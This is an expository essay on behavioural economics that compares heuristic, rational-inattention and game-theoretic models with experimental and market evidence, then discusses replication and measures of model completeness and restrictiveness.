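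Berg and Gigerenzer's clearest example of a rule that people really follow is how baseball fielders catch a high ball. Fielders keep the angle at which they look up at the ball roughly constant as they run, and this brings them to the right place. An economist following Friedman might say that a fielder catches the ball as if he had solved the equations for its flight. But fielders often run backwards first and then forwards, and they are bad at pointing to where the ball will land, neither of which fits someone who has calculated the landing point. The two accounts also lead to different advice. A coach who believed in the equations might put up a screen showing the wind speed, while one who knew the rule would work on players' running and eyesight.

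### Are heuristics as-if models too?

Ivan Moscati, a historian and philosopher of economics, replies that the heuristic models are as-if models too. The designers of the priority heuristic say that people don't use it when one gamble is better in every respect or has at least twice the average payoff of the other. To know whether to use the rule, a person would first have to calculate both averages, which is the work the rule was supposed to save. The rule also requires working out a tenth of the largest prize, which few people notice themselves doing. Experiments show that people pay attention to middling outcomes, which the rule ignores. When Eric Johnson and colleagues (2008) tracked which figures people looked at, they didn't find the sequence the rule implies.

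Moscati sees no scandal in this, because a theorist who doesn't know what goes on in people's heads can still use an imagined mechanism to organize findings, predict choices and suggest ways to influence them. Psychologists explain the same choices by personality, emotion or intelligence, and nobody can yet say which account is true. Moscati limits his claim to present-day theories of decision and allows that better evidence about the mind could change this.

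This argument is convincing about the priority heuristic, but it gives up a true account of how people decide, which the fielder example shows to be useful. A theorist who only wants to predict whether a fielder will catch the ball can use either account, but someone who wants to help him catch more needs to know how he really does it.

Critics also ask how people choose their rules. If psychologists can explain one choice by take-the-best, another by satisficing and a third by an equal split, they have as much freedom to fit the data as economists with spare parameters. In 2006 Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed that people learn which rules work best. Their subjects chose between pairs of companies and found out each time whether they were right. They moved towards take-the-best when the best clue outweighed the rest, and towards weighing all the clues when it didn't. This makes the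 theory testable where people get quick feedback, but it explains much less about how they handle unfamiliar problems.

### Putting a price on attention

Another way to predict how people will think is to assume that they think as much as it is worth their while to. In rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims proposed in 2003, a person chooses what to find out, and how precisely, before she chooses what to do. She maximizes

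*E[u(a, s)] − λ(H<sub>before</sub> − E[H<sub>after</sub>])*

Here *a* is her action, *s* is the state of the world and *E* is an average over what might happen. *H* is the entropy of her beliefs, a measure of uncertainty. It equals −Σ*p* ln *p* over the possible states and is zero when she is certain. The expression in brackets is the uncertainty she expects to remove, and *λ* is the penalty for each unit removed.

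Suppose two flats look alike, but one is worth 10 to the woman and the other 8, and *λ* is 1. If she picks at random, she gets 9 on average. If she investigates until she is certain, she gets 10, but investigating takes away 0.69 and leaves 9.31. She does best to investigate until she has an 88 percent chance of picking the better flat, which takes away only 0.33 and leaves 9.43 on average. She then picks the wrong flat about one time in eight, but investigating further would leave her worse off. If the better flat were worth 15, she would pick it 99.9 percent of the time.

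Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They sent applications to employers and landlords and tracked how closely the recipients read them. Employers, who reject most applicants, read applications from people with minority names less closely, while landlords, who accept applicants more readily, read them more closely. Both groups read more closely when, given their prejudices, the information was more likely to change their decision.

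Laboratory tests support the general idea better than the formula. Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh (2023) found that people pay more attention when more is at stake, but that the entropy formula mispredicts how much more. The formula also does not account for some things being harder to tell apart than others. The theory itself does not fit easily with biases such as base-rate neglect, which hardly shrink when experimenters multiply the rewards.

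### Thinking with a few samples

Psychologists have developed a similar approach called resource-rational analysis, which looks for the best way to use a mind with limited time and computing power. Suppose a person must bet on which of two things will happen, and the chance of the first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If she guesses, she wins half the time. If she knew the true chance, she would win 75 percent of the time. If she can only imagine one outcome, drawn at random according to the true chance, and bets on it, she wins 67 percent of the time. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority raises that only to 70 percent. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that people often decide after very few such samples because taking more would not be worth the time.

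With so few samples, it matters which outcomes come to mind. Suppose a householder faces a 1 percent chance each year of a flood that would cost $10,000, an average loss of $100 a year. She imagines ten possible years. If floods come to mind as often as they happen, then about 90 percent of the time she imagines no flood at all and decides that insurance is worthless. The rest of the time she puts the average loss at $1,000 or more. If floods instead come to mind half the time, and she corrects for this by counting each one as a loss of $200, her estimates still average $100, but their typical error falls from $315 to $32.

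In 2018, Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu proposed that people judge risks by imagining a few possible outcomes. The more extreme an outcome is, the more readily people imagine it relative to how often it happens, and with so few samples they correct for this only in part. People would then overrate dramatic causes of death and give too much weight to long shots, as Kahneman and Tversky found. These errors would be a side effect of making good use of a small sample. But the theorist chooses the limits, and a clever modeller can often find one that would make a given bias efficient, so the theory needs independent evidence about the mind's actual limits.

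### Deciding how much to decide

To work out that she should stop at an 88 percent chance of finding the better flat, the woman would have to compare every possible way of investigating the two flats, which is harder than comparing the flats. The economist Sidney Winter made this objection in the 1960s. If she can't solve the original problem, she can't solve the larger one either. She could think about how to investigate only for as long as that is worthwhile, but then she would have to work out how long that is, and the same problem would come up again without end.

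The economist Barton Lipman answered that the modeller solves the harder problem to represent the woman's behavior, without claiming that she solved it. Berg and Gigerenzer reply that this is Friedman's as-if defence again. Resource-rational theorists can say instead that evolution or experience did the optimizing in advance, so she only has to apply a habit that has worked before. That is plausible for judging distances or choosing groceries, but less so for insuring a house or picking a pension, because people get little practice at these, as Thaler pointed out.

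Satisficing avoids the regress because the woman never claims to stop at the best moment. But she has no guarantee that her standard is good. If she moves once a decade, she can't learn a good standard by trial and error, though she can ask a friend who moved last year.

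## Other people and markets

Landlords and other flat hunters react to what the woman does, so she has to predict them while they try to predict her. The trains behind the railway flat, by contrast, run to the same timetable whether or not she rents it.

Suppose a woman and her friend each have time to apply for only one of two flats. Both value the first flat at 10 and the second at 8. If they apply for different flats, each gets the one they applied for. If they apply for the same flat, the landlord tosses a coin and the loser gets nothing, so applying is worth an average of 5 each for the first flat and 4 each for the second. If the friend applies for the first flat, the woman does better with the second (8 against 5). If the friend applies for the second, she does better with the first (10 against 4). When they apply for different flats, neither can gain by switching alone. Economists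 call such a combination of choices a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, who defined it in 1950.

Economists usually also assume that people hold correct beliefs about one another. Without this assumption, the woman and her friend could each expect the other to settle for the second flat, in which case both would apply for the first and one would end up with nothing. Economists usually assume self-interest too, so the 10 and the 8 measure only what each person gets. But an equilibrium doesn't require self-interest. If the woman would feel bad about taking the better flat, an economist could lower her 10 and work out the equilibrium again.

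When people don't behave as the theory predicts, the theory may be wrong to assume that they are self-interested or that they correctly predict what others will do. The ultimatum game mostly tests self-interest, because the person who moves last doesn't have to predict anyone's choice.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. They play once, usually without learning each other's names. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this offers as little as possible.

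Werner Güth and colleagues first ran the ultimatum game in 1982, and people don't play it as the rational-agent model predicts. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), 71 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the money, about 4 percent were below a fifth, and almost none were above half. Higher stakes changed little. When Lisa Cameron ran the game in Indonesia with a sum worth three months' income to her subjects, 57 percent of offers were still between 40 and 50 percent. Thaler and his Chicago colleague Alex Imas recently repeated the classic experiments for a book, and the ultimatum results held up, according to *Behavioral Economics Anomalies*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave.

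Nearly all the early subjects were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with stakes of a day or two's wages. The average offer in industrial societies is about 44 percent, and responders there refuse offers below a fifth roughly half the time. The small-scale societies varied much more:

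| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza in small camps, Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

In the ultimatum game, the Lamelara of Indonesia, who hunt whales in crews of a dozen or more, offered 58 percent on average. Some of the Gnau and their neighbours, the Au, refused offers of more than half. In their societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, and Henrich and colleagues think people treated the game like the daily situation it most resembled.

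No group behaved as the self-interested model predicts. The Machiguenga came closest, since their responders accepted almost anything, but their proposers still offered a quarter of the stake when they could apparently have offered much less. Average offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together. These two measures explained 68 percent of the variation between groups, while individual differences in age, sex and wealth explained almost none of it. The comparison covers fewer than twenty groups, which the researchers ranked themselves, so it is better evidence that customs matter than that markets teach people to share.

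### A taste for equal shares

Fehr and Schmidt kept the assumption that people choose the best available option and changed only what they want. A person *i* who receives *x<sub>i</sub>* while another person *j* receives *x<sub>j</sub>* has utility

*U<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> − α<sub>i</sub> max(x<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>, 0) − β<sub>i</sub> max(x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>, 0)*

The envy parameter *α* measures how much a person dislikes having less than the other person, and the guilt parameter *β* measures how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *α* is at least as large as *β*, which amounts to loss aversion with the other person's share as the reference point.

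Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share *s* of less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − *s*, which is 1 − 2*s* more than the responder gets. Accepting is therefore worth *s* − *α*(1 − 2*s*) to her, and refusing is worth zero because both get nothing. She accepts if

*s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)*

With an *α* of 0.5, the smallest share she accepts is 0.5/2, or a quarter of the money. A fifth would be worth 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1 to her, so she would rather both players got nothing. An *α* of 1 raises the minimum to a third.

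Generous offers in the ultimatum game aren't good evidence of generosity, because a selfish proposer may make them to avoid being refused. To match the experiments, Fehr and Schmidt supposed that *α*, which measures how much a person dislikes getting less than someone else, is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for 30 percent, 1 for 30 percent and 4 for 10 percent. If a completely selfish proposer offers a quarter of the money, 60 percent of responders accept, and he earns 0.6 × 0.75 = 45 percent of it on average. Offering a third is best for him, because 90 percent accept and he earns 60 percent. Everyone accepts four-ninths, but that leaves him only 56 percent. Refusals are good evidence against self-interest, because a responder who turns down a positive amount gives up money and gains none.

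### The same people under different rules

Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain why people seem fair in some experiments and ruthless in others. In a game that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers made offers to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Within five or six rounds, the proposers were offering almost everything, as the self-interested model predicts.

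People who dislike inequality would do the same. With more than two players, the theory averages each player's comparisons with the others. Take a proposer with an *α* of 0.5 and a *β* of 0.25, when the best offer so far is 80 percent. If he loses, he gets nothing while the responder and the winner share the money, and his utility is −0.5/9 ≈ −0.06. If he wins by offering slightly more than 80 percent, he keeps almost 20 percent, and his utility is about 0.12 after subtracting his envy of the responder and his guilt towards the eight losers. He can't prevent an unequal result, so he is better off winning. Since every other proposer reasons the same way, the offers climb to 100 percent.

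Fehr and Schmidt concluded that competition makes fairness irrelevant when no competitor can punish the person who takes the gains. A shopper who thinks a price unfair can only go without, but a worker who thinks her wage unfair can work less hard, which may be one reason employers avoid cutting wages even when plenty of people want the job.

A small rule change can also make selfish people cooperate. In one common game, four people each decide how much to put into a shared pot, and every dollar in it pays each of them 40 cents. A contributor loses 60 cents on every dollar, though the group as a whole gains 60. Across a dozen experiments with games like this, 73 percent of subjects contributed nothing in the last round. When Fehr and Simon Gächter let people pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing the contributions, about 80 percent contributed everything in the last round. Cooperation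 was lower when the groups changed from round to round, but the usual self-interested model predicts no contributions and no punishment in either case.

### Does envy carry over from one game to another?

If *α* and *β* describe what a person wants, they should predict her behavior in every game. The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked accused Fehr and Schmidt of claiming more about this than their data supported. In *On Inequity Aversion* (2009), Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had never claimed to have estimated a unique set of parameters, and had called their own test crude. Binmore and Shaked favored a different explanation, that people bring social norms into the laboratory and give them up if they don't work. Fehr and Schmidt objected that without a rule for which norm applies, this explanation can fit any result.

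In *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked replied by pointing to the one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Fewer than half of newcomers defect, but about 90 percent do after about ten trials. This change makes the first few rounds a doubtful measure of people's tastes. Fehr and Schmidt could answer that even people who dislike inequality stop cooperating once they expect others to defect.

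Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, ran a more direct test, in which the same 61 people played four games. They estimated each person's *α* from the ultimatum game and *β* from a game about giving up money for an equal split. The theory came close to predicting how many people would make each choice, but it was much worse at predicting which people would. It predicted that the 33 people with a *β* above 0.5 would offer half in the ultimatum game. In fact 29 people offered half, but only 18 of them were among those 33, and the other 11 came from the remaining 28 people. In a game like the one with the common pot, the theory predicted that 20 people would contribute nothing. The actual number was 17, but 13 of the 20 contributed something.

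Later estimates also depend on the task. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average *α* of 0.47, which implies a smallest acceptable share of 24 percent. But *α* was higher in estimates from games between people than in estimates from decisions one person makes alone. About 40 percent of the estimates were zero or negative.

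One reason may be that people respond to intentions as well as amounts. In 2003 Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher limited proposers to two possible offers. When the alternative was an equal split, 44 percent of responders refused an offer of 2 out of 10. When the alternative was to offer nothing, only 9 percent refused it. The amounts were the same, so *α* can't explain the difference. Fehr and Schmidt's formula describes group behavior in particular games fairly well, but it poorly predicts how a given person will behave in the next game.

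### Guessing what others will guess

Another game tests whether people hold correct beliefs about one another. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize.

The average can't be more than 100, so nobody should guess above 67. If everyone realizes this, the average can't be more than 67, and nobody should guess above 44. Repeating the argument rules out every number except 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

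In Nagel's (1995) *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, the average first guess was about 37, so the winning number was close to 25. Anyone who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost, because 0 is the right answer only if everyone else chooses it too.

Level-k reasoning is the usual behavioral explanation. Level-0 players pick at random, so their guesses average 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. Nagel found clusters of guesses near 33 and 22. Each player above level 0 makes the best guess given their beliefs but underestimates how far the others have thought. The theory therefore drops the assumption that players have correct beliefs about each other and keeps the rest of the rational-agent model.

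Level-k theory needs a starting guess, and in Nagel's game that guess, 50, comes from the limits of 0 and 100. Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019), in *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*, removed the limits and gave players private signals that could help them coordinate, and guesses moved closer to equilibrium. A person's level also isn't a stable trait. Georganas, Healy and Weber had people play two families of games and found no correlation between their levels in the two. So an economist who knows that someone reasons two steps ahead in Nagel's game can't say how far ahead she will reason when negotiating rent.

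The game also shows that naive players can change how everyone else should play. If half the players always say 50 and the other half reason perfectly, the reasoners should guess 25, because the average is then 37.5 and two-thirds of that is 25. They guess higher than they would if everyone reasoned perfectly because they correctly expect the naive players to say 50.

### When individual errors cancel out

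In 1985 the economists John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman pointed out that when people do better by acting differently from others, those who anticipate other people's mistakes can offset them. Suppose a hundred people are looking for flats in two equally good districts, north and south, with fifty flats each. Fifty read a newspaper article praising the north and all go there. If the other fifty know about the article, they go south, and everybody finds a flat, as they would have without the article.

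Demand can fall when a price rises even if nobody reasons about what to buy. In Becker's model, a thousand households divide $12 at random between apples and bread. When the price of an apple doubles from $1 to $2, they buy half as many on average. Demand falls even if the government gives each household another $6, so that it can still afford the old average of six apples and $6 worth of bread. Households then spend an average of $9 of their $18 on apples, which buys four and a half, because fewer of the combinations they can afford include many apples. Becker also showed that demand falls if households stick to their habits until they can no longer afford them. His argument explains the direction in which demand moves, but it doesn't show that any household got what it wanted.

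Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with computer programs that made random offers. In their market, buyers called out bids and sellers called out asking prices, and a trade took place whenever a bid met an asking price. The programs had no memory and didn't try to make money. Their only rule, which Gode and Sunder called a budget constraint, was that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. The programs still achieved close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did.

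Suppose a seller has a bicycle that cost her $20 and is worth $80 to one buyer and $30 to another. She keeps meeting one of them at random until she makes a deal. Each time, she asks a random price between $20 and $100, and the buyer bids a random amount between zero and what the bicycle is worth to him. The first buyer reaches a deal in 28 percent of his meetings and the second in 2 percent, so the first gets the bicycle 93 percent of the time. The average gain, meaning the bicycle's worth to the buyer minus its cost to the seller, is about $57 out of a possible $60. If both buyers instead bid random amounts up to $100, whatever the bicycle is worth to them, each is equally likely to get it and the average gain falls to $35.

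In 1997 Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that the random traders' average price comes close to the equilibrium price only in markets where supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. The rule also assumes that buyers know what the good is worth to them. Gym members who expect to go twice as often as they will don't know what a membership is worth to them, and Thaler argues that competition won't teach them. A gym earns more from a member who rarely comes than it would by explaining that ten-visit passes are cheaper. Similarly, mortgage lenders made money on loans with low introductory rates, while there is little money in talking people out of bad loans.

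### Why traders don't always correct prices

The rational-agent model should work best in financial markets, because traders can profit from other people's mistakes. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short by borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. Even if most investors misjudge what a share is worth, a few well-informed traders could push its price back to the correct level.

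Thaler separates two claims in the efficient market hypothesis, which the Chicago economist Eugene Fama made famous. The first is that investors can't reliably beat the market. This is at least roughly true, as studies since the 1960s have found that actively managed funds on average don't. The second is that prices are right, meaning that a share's price reflects what the company is worth. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because investors may be unable to profit from a wrong price.

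The Herzfeld Caribbean Basin Fund trades under the symbol CUBA, although it owned no Cuban securities. Its shares usually sold for 10 to 15 percent less than the value of the American and Mexican shares it held. When President Obama announced in December 2014 that the United States would relax its policy towards Cuba, the fund's price jumped to 70 percent above the value of those holdings. The holdings barely changed in value, and the gap took about a year to close.

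A trader who bets that a gap between two prices will close can lose a lot of money if it widens first. Suppose a fund share backed by $100 of holdings sells for $130. She borrows a share, sells it for $130, and buys the holdings for $100, expecting to make $30 when the prices meet. If the share rises to $170 first while the holdings stay at $100, she has lost $40 on paper, and the lender wants more collateral. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that professionals are especially exposed to this risk because they mostly trade with other people's money, and clients who see the loss may withdraw just when the opportunity is best. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage, where arbitrage means profiting from a difference between two prices that should be equal.

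Sometimes traders can't make the trade that would correct a wrong price. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, give the example of 3Com, a technology company that sold a small part of its Palm division to the public in 2000 and promised to give its own shareholders the rest. Each 3Com shareholder would receive about 1.5 Palm shares per 3Com share, and these were worth $145 when Palm closed its first day at $95. But 3Com itself closed at $82, so investors were valuing the rest of a profitable company at minus $63 a share, although it had about $10 a share in cash. The mistake was easy to see, but few Palm shares were on the market yet, and traders who wanted to sell them short found them difficult and expensive to borrow.

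### Bubbles and the market as a whole

These cases are convincing because the right price is known. Nobody knows the right price of the whole stock market, so economists can't prove that technology shares were overpriced in 1999.

Experimenters can set an asset's value in a laboratory. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams (1988) had subjects trade an asset that paid an average of 24 cents in each of 15 periods and was worth nothing afterwards. Its value was $3.60 at the start and fell by 24 cents each period, as the instructions explained. Prices typically started too low, rose well above the asset's value and crashed near the end.

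A trader might sensibly pay more than an asset is worth if she expects someone else to pay even more, as in the guessing game. But in 2001 Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Plott found bubbles even when buyers couldn't resell, so some people were making mistakes. When Ernan Haruvy and Noussair allowed short selling, prices fell, but often to less than the asset was worth.

For the real stock market, Robert Shiller of Yale devised a test in 1981. If a share's price *p* is the best forecast of the dividends it will pay, discounted to today, then their actual discounted value *p\** equals *p* plus a forecast error. The error must be unrelated to *p*, or investors could use *p* to improve the forecast. It follows that

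*variance of p\* = variance of p + variance of the error*

so prices should vary less than the dividends' discounted value does. Shiller found that American share prices had varied 5 to 13 times too much.

Fama's answer is that any test of whether a market is rational also tests an assumption about the return investors require. A share that pays a $4 dividend growing by 2 percent a year is worth 4 / (0.06 − 0.02) = $100 if investors require a return of 6 percent. If they accept 5 percent, it is worth about $133, although its dividends haven't changed. Changes in investors' willingness to bear risk could therefore make prices in a rational market swing much as they do in Shiller's data. Fama and Shiller still disagreed about this when they shared the Nobel prize in 2013.

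Later research found that high prices relative to dividends tend to come before low returns, which could mean either that investors accept lower returns or that they are too optimistic. In 2014, Robin Greenwood and Shleifer used surveys to test these explanations and found that investors expect high returns after prices have risen, when returns are in fact likely to be low. This supports Shiller's view that investors are too optimistic, unless their survey answers differ from the beliefs they trade on. It doesn't show how wrong prices are. Thaler accepts the economist Fischer Black's suggestion that a market is efficient if prices are usually between half and twice the true value. By that standard, nearly all markets would count as efficient.

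### Does experience remove the errors?

Laboratory bubbles shrink when the same people trade a second time, and they nearly vanish the third time. In 2005 Martin Dufwenberg and colleagues found that most of the bubble disappeared even when only a third of the traders were experienced. But Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Smith (2008) gave experienced traders more cash and less certain dividends, and the bubbles came back. The subjects' experience in one market only partly prepared them for another.

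People don't always learn even in simple settings. Kahneman and Thaler gave MBA students a form with the numbers 1 to 20 printed under heads and again under tails. The students circled any five entries, and the experimenters tossed a coin and drew a number. A winning entry paid $2 under heads and $3 under tails. Circling only tails is clearly best, and about half the students did so. Over nine more rounds with cash prizes, one student discovered this strategy and another abandoned it. Someone who circles heads still wins now and then, which seems to confirm the choice.

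The dealers List studied were readier than other people to swap one collectible for another. Experience may have made them so, or they may have become dealers because they had never been attached to their goods. List tested this in 2011 by inducing randomly chosen people to trade more, and they too became readier to swap. This is good evidence that practice can remove an anomaly when people repeat the same trade many times and soon see the results.

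Professional investors trade often and for high stakes, but they can be better at buying than at selling. Klakow Akepanidtaworn, Imas and colleagues (2023) studied institutional portfolios that averaged $573 million. The shares the managers bought outperformed randomly chosen ones. The shares they sold went on to outperform their other holdings, so they would have earned more by choosing what to sell at random. They tended to sell the holdings that had recently risen or fallen the most, and among those, the ones they had bought most recently. According to Markus' Academy, the extra return came from these recent purchases.

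The researchers attribute this to attention, since managers study what to buy but sell mainly to raise cash for those purchases. Managers made better selling decisions on days when a company announced its earnings and they had a reason to look closely. Feedback may matter too, because managers see daily how their holdings are doing but have little reason to track shares they have sold.

None of this is visible in the market as a whole, where prices stay hard to predict. An economist who starts from the rational-agent model can easily conclude from this that traders are rational, and assume that competition and short selling have corrected any mispricing. Behavioral economists tend to make the opposite mistake, inferring distorted prices from individual biases without asking how people trade. Gode and Sunder's programs did well without thinking because a rule stopped them from making losing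 trades. Buyers of the CUBA fund could overpay for months because nobody had the right to exchange its shares for the fund's assets.

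## Measuring how much each model captures

Economists can point to failures in both kinds of model, but to choose between them, they also need to know whether other researchers get the same results when they repeat an experiment, and how much of people's behavior each model predicts.

### Which results hold up

For their 2025 book, *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler and Imas repeated most of the experiments behind Thaler's old columns on anomalies. In *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better*, an extract published by Chicago Booth, they report that the endowment effect, hyperbolic discounting, social preferences and loss aversion held up. They put their instructions, code and results online so that readers can repeat the experiments.

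They offer two reasons for this success. Thaler chose large effects for his columns. For instance, sellers want about twice what buyers will pay, and about half of people cooperate in games where a selfish player never would. Experimental economists also publish their full instructions, and anyone who extends an experiment usually reruns the original for comparison. David Grether and Plott replicated one of the psychologists' findings while trying to disprove it. In these "preference reversals", people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

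These are good reasons to trust the famous anomalies, but those had already survived decades of scrutiny when Thaler and Imas tested them. A typical new result is less likely to replicate. In 2016 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments that two leading economics journals had published a few years earlier. Eleven gave a significant effect in the same direction as the original, and the effects were on average about two-thirds of their original size. In a similar psychology project a year earlier, only 36 percent of about 100 replications gave a significant result.

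Thaler and Imas distinguish whether an effect replicates from whether its size carries over to other settings. Loss aversion replicates reliably, but it is stronger in some settings than in others, and they regard this variation as a clue to what causes it. An economist who takes a loss-aversion coefficient of 2 from gambles and uses it to predict how homeowners price their houses is assuming that the coefficient is the same in both settings, which repeating the gambles can't test.

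Replicating a result does not show why people behave as they do. For example, the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money replicates well, but Enke and colleagues reproduced most of it with payments that involved no delay.

### Completeness

Every model is wrong somewhere, so a replicated anomaly is not enough reason to drop one. It would help to know how much of the predictable behavior the model captures, which raw accuracy doesn't measure. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) points out that correctly predicting 55 percent of a share price's ups and downs is remarkably good, but the same accuracy for the movements of the Earth is terrible.

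They therefore compare a model's error with the error of a naive rule and with the lowest error that anyone could achieve using the same information:

*completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)*

They applied this to 8,906 valuations from 179 students in Zurich. Each student had stated the cash value of 50 gambles with two possible outcomes, half of them over gains and half over losses. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the students' valuations. The researchers fitted each model to nine-tenths of the data, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth.

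The best possible rule is a table that lists the average answer for each gamble. Students gave different answers to the same gamble, so no rule based only on the prizes and probabilities can predict them all, and the average comes closest.

| Rule | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Table of average answers | 65.58 | 100% |

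The table of averages improves on expected value by 103.81 − 65.58 = 38.23. Prospect theory achieves 95 percent of that improvement (36.43), and expected utility achieves 11 percent (4.14).

Expected utility probably deserves a better score than 11 percent. The researchers compared a gamble's utility with the cash value that students named, without first converting the utility back into money. With *u(x) = x<sup>0.8</sup>*, for example, their formula predicts that a sure 100 is worth about 40. A strongly curved utility function therefore fits badly whatever people's attitudes to risk are, and the best fit was an almost straight line, which gives nearly the same predictions as expected value. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) made the conversion and used 44 groups of subjects. Expected utility's error was still, on average, 21 percent above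 that of a flexible algorithm, while prospect theory's was 6 percent above.

The 95 percent score also doesn't test loss aversion, because none of the 50 gambles mixed gains with losses. The students valued the gambles on price lists, where careless answers can look like probability weighting, as Oprea's critics pointed out. Predicting such answers raises prospect theory's score, whatever their cause.

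Even the best possible rule makes large errors. The typical error, which is the square root of each figure in the table, is 10.2 for expected value and 8.1 for the table of averages. Most of the remaining error comes from disagreement among the students, which no formula based on the gamble alone can predict. The researchers then sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five gambles and predicted the other 45 gambles separately for each group. The lowest achievable squared error fell to 55.45, and prospect theory came close with 57.14. Learning more about the person should therefore improve predictions of these valuations more than refining the formula for the gamble, which can add little.

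### Games and imitated coin flips

Behavioral models of other kinds of decision score anywhere from 10 to 97 percent.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues also tested the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k reasoning, on games in which each player chooses one of three actions. The model assumes that each player believes the others are a mixture of less sophisticated types. Across 359 games, its error rate was 49 percent, compared with 67 percent for random guessing and 41 percent for predicting the most common choice in each game. The model was therefore 68 percent complete.

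A second set contained 161 games in which level-k players never reach the outcome with the highest total payoff. The model's error was lower here, at 44 percent, but so was the lowest possible error, at 34 percent, and completeness was about the same as before, at 67 percent. In 175 games where the level-1 choice was much better than the alternatives against a random opponent, completeness rose to 97 percent. The model predicted the level-1 choice in every one of these games, so its assumptions about more sophisticated players did not improve the score.

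How complete a theory looks depends partly on which games experimenters choose. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes how she and Drew Fudenberg trained an algorithm to find games in which the level-1 model would predict people's choices badly. When people played those games, the model predicted their choices badly. Liang and Fudenberg also examined games where a flexible algorithm predicted choices correctly and the level-1 model did not. Players in those games were avoiding risky actions, and when the researchers added risk aversion to the level-1 model, it predicted as well as the algorithm.

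The lowest scores come from coin flips. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues asked people online to type strings of eight heads and tails that looked like the work of a fair coin, and collected 21,975 usable strings. They then tested how well models could predict the eighth flip from the first seven. Always giving heads a probability of one half produces an average squared error of 0.25. Two models of the gambler's fallacy reduced the error to 0.2494 and 0.2492, while a table of what people wrote after each of the 128 possible beginnings reduced it to 0.2441. The models were therefore 10 and 14 percent complete, meaning they achieved those shares of the table's improvement.

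Even those low scores are uncertain, because the models beat guessing by only about one standard error. A table of what people usually did next after each number of heads in the first seven flips scores 59 percent. So people do try to balance heads and tails, as psychologists have long said, but economists' formulas for this habit miss most of it.

### Whether a model could have fitted anything

Prospect theory's 95 percent could mean that people value gambles the way it describes, or that the theory is flexible enough to fit almost any set of answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) tested this in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* by fitting the theory to made-up answers.

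The researchers took the 25 gambles over gains from the Zurich data and generated a random value for each. Each value had to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a gamble that was better than another in every respect could not be worth less. For each set of random values, they found the parameters that made prospect theory fit best, then divided its remaining error by the error of expected value. Restrictiveness is the average of this ratio over many sets. A model scores 0 if it can fit any set perfectly and 1 if it never improves on expected value.

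Prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.29 (0.28 in a later version of the study), meaning that on average it removed 71 percent of the error in random data. Its removal of 95 percent of the error in real data is therefore less impressive than it first looks. Restrictiveness rose to 0.50 on gambles with three outcomes, so a good fit to those gambles is stronger evidence for the theory.

The researchers also tried simpler versions. The full version has one parameter for the curvature of the value function, one for the shape of the probability weights and one that raises or lowers all the weights together.

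| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature, shape and height of weights | 95% | 0.29 |
| Shape and height of weights | 91% | 0.49 |
| Curvature and shape of weights | 84% | 0.43 |
| Curvature only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

The version with weights and no curvature fits people's behavior almost as well as the full version and rules out far more possible behavior. It is also more complete and more restrictive than the version with curvature and shape. Both of these versions have two parameters, so counting parameters is a poor way to judge flexibility.

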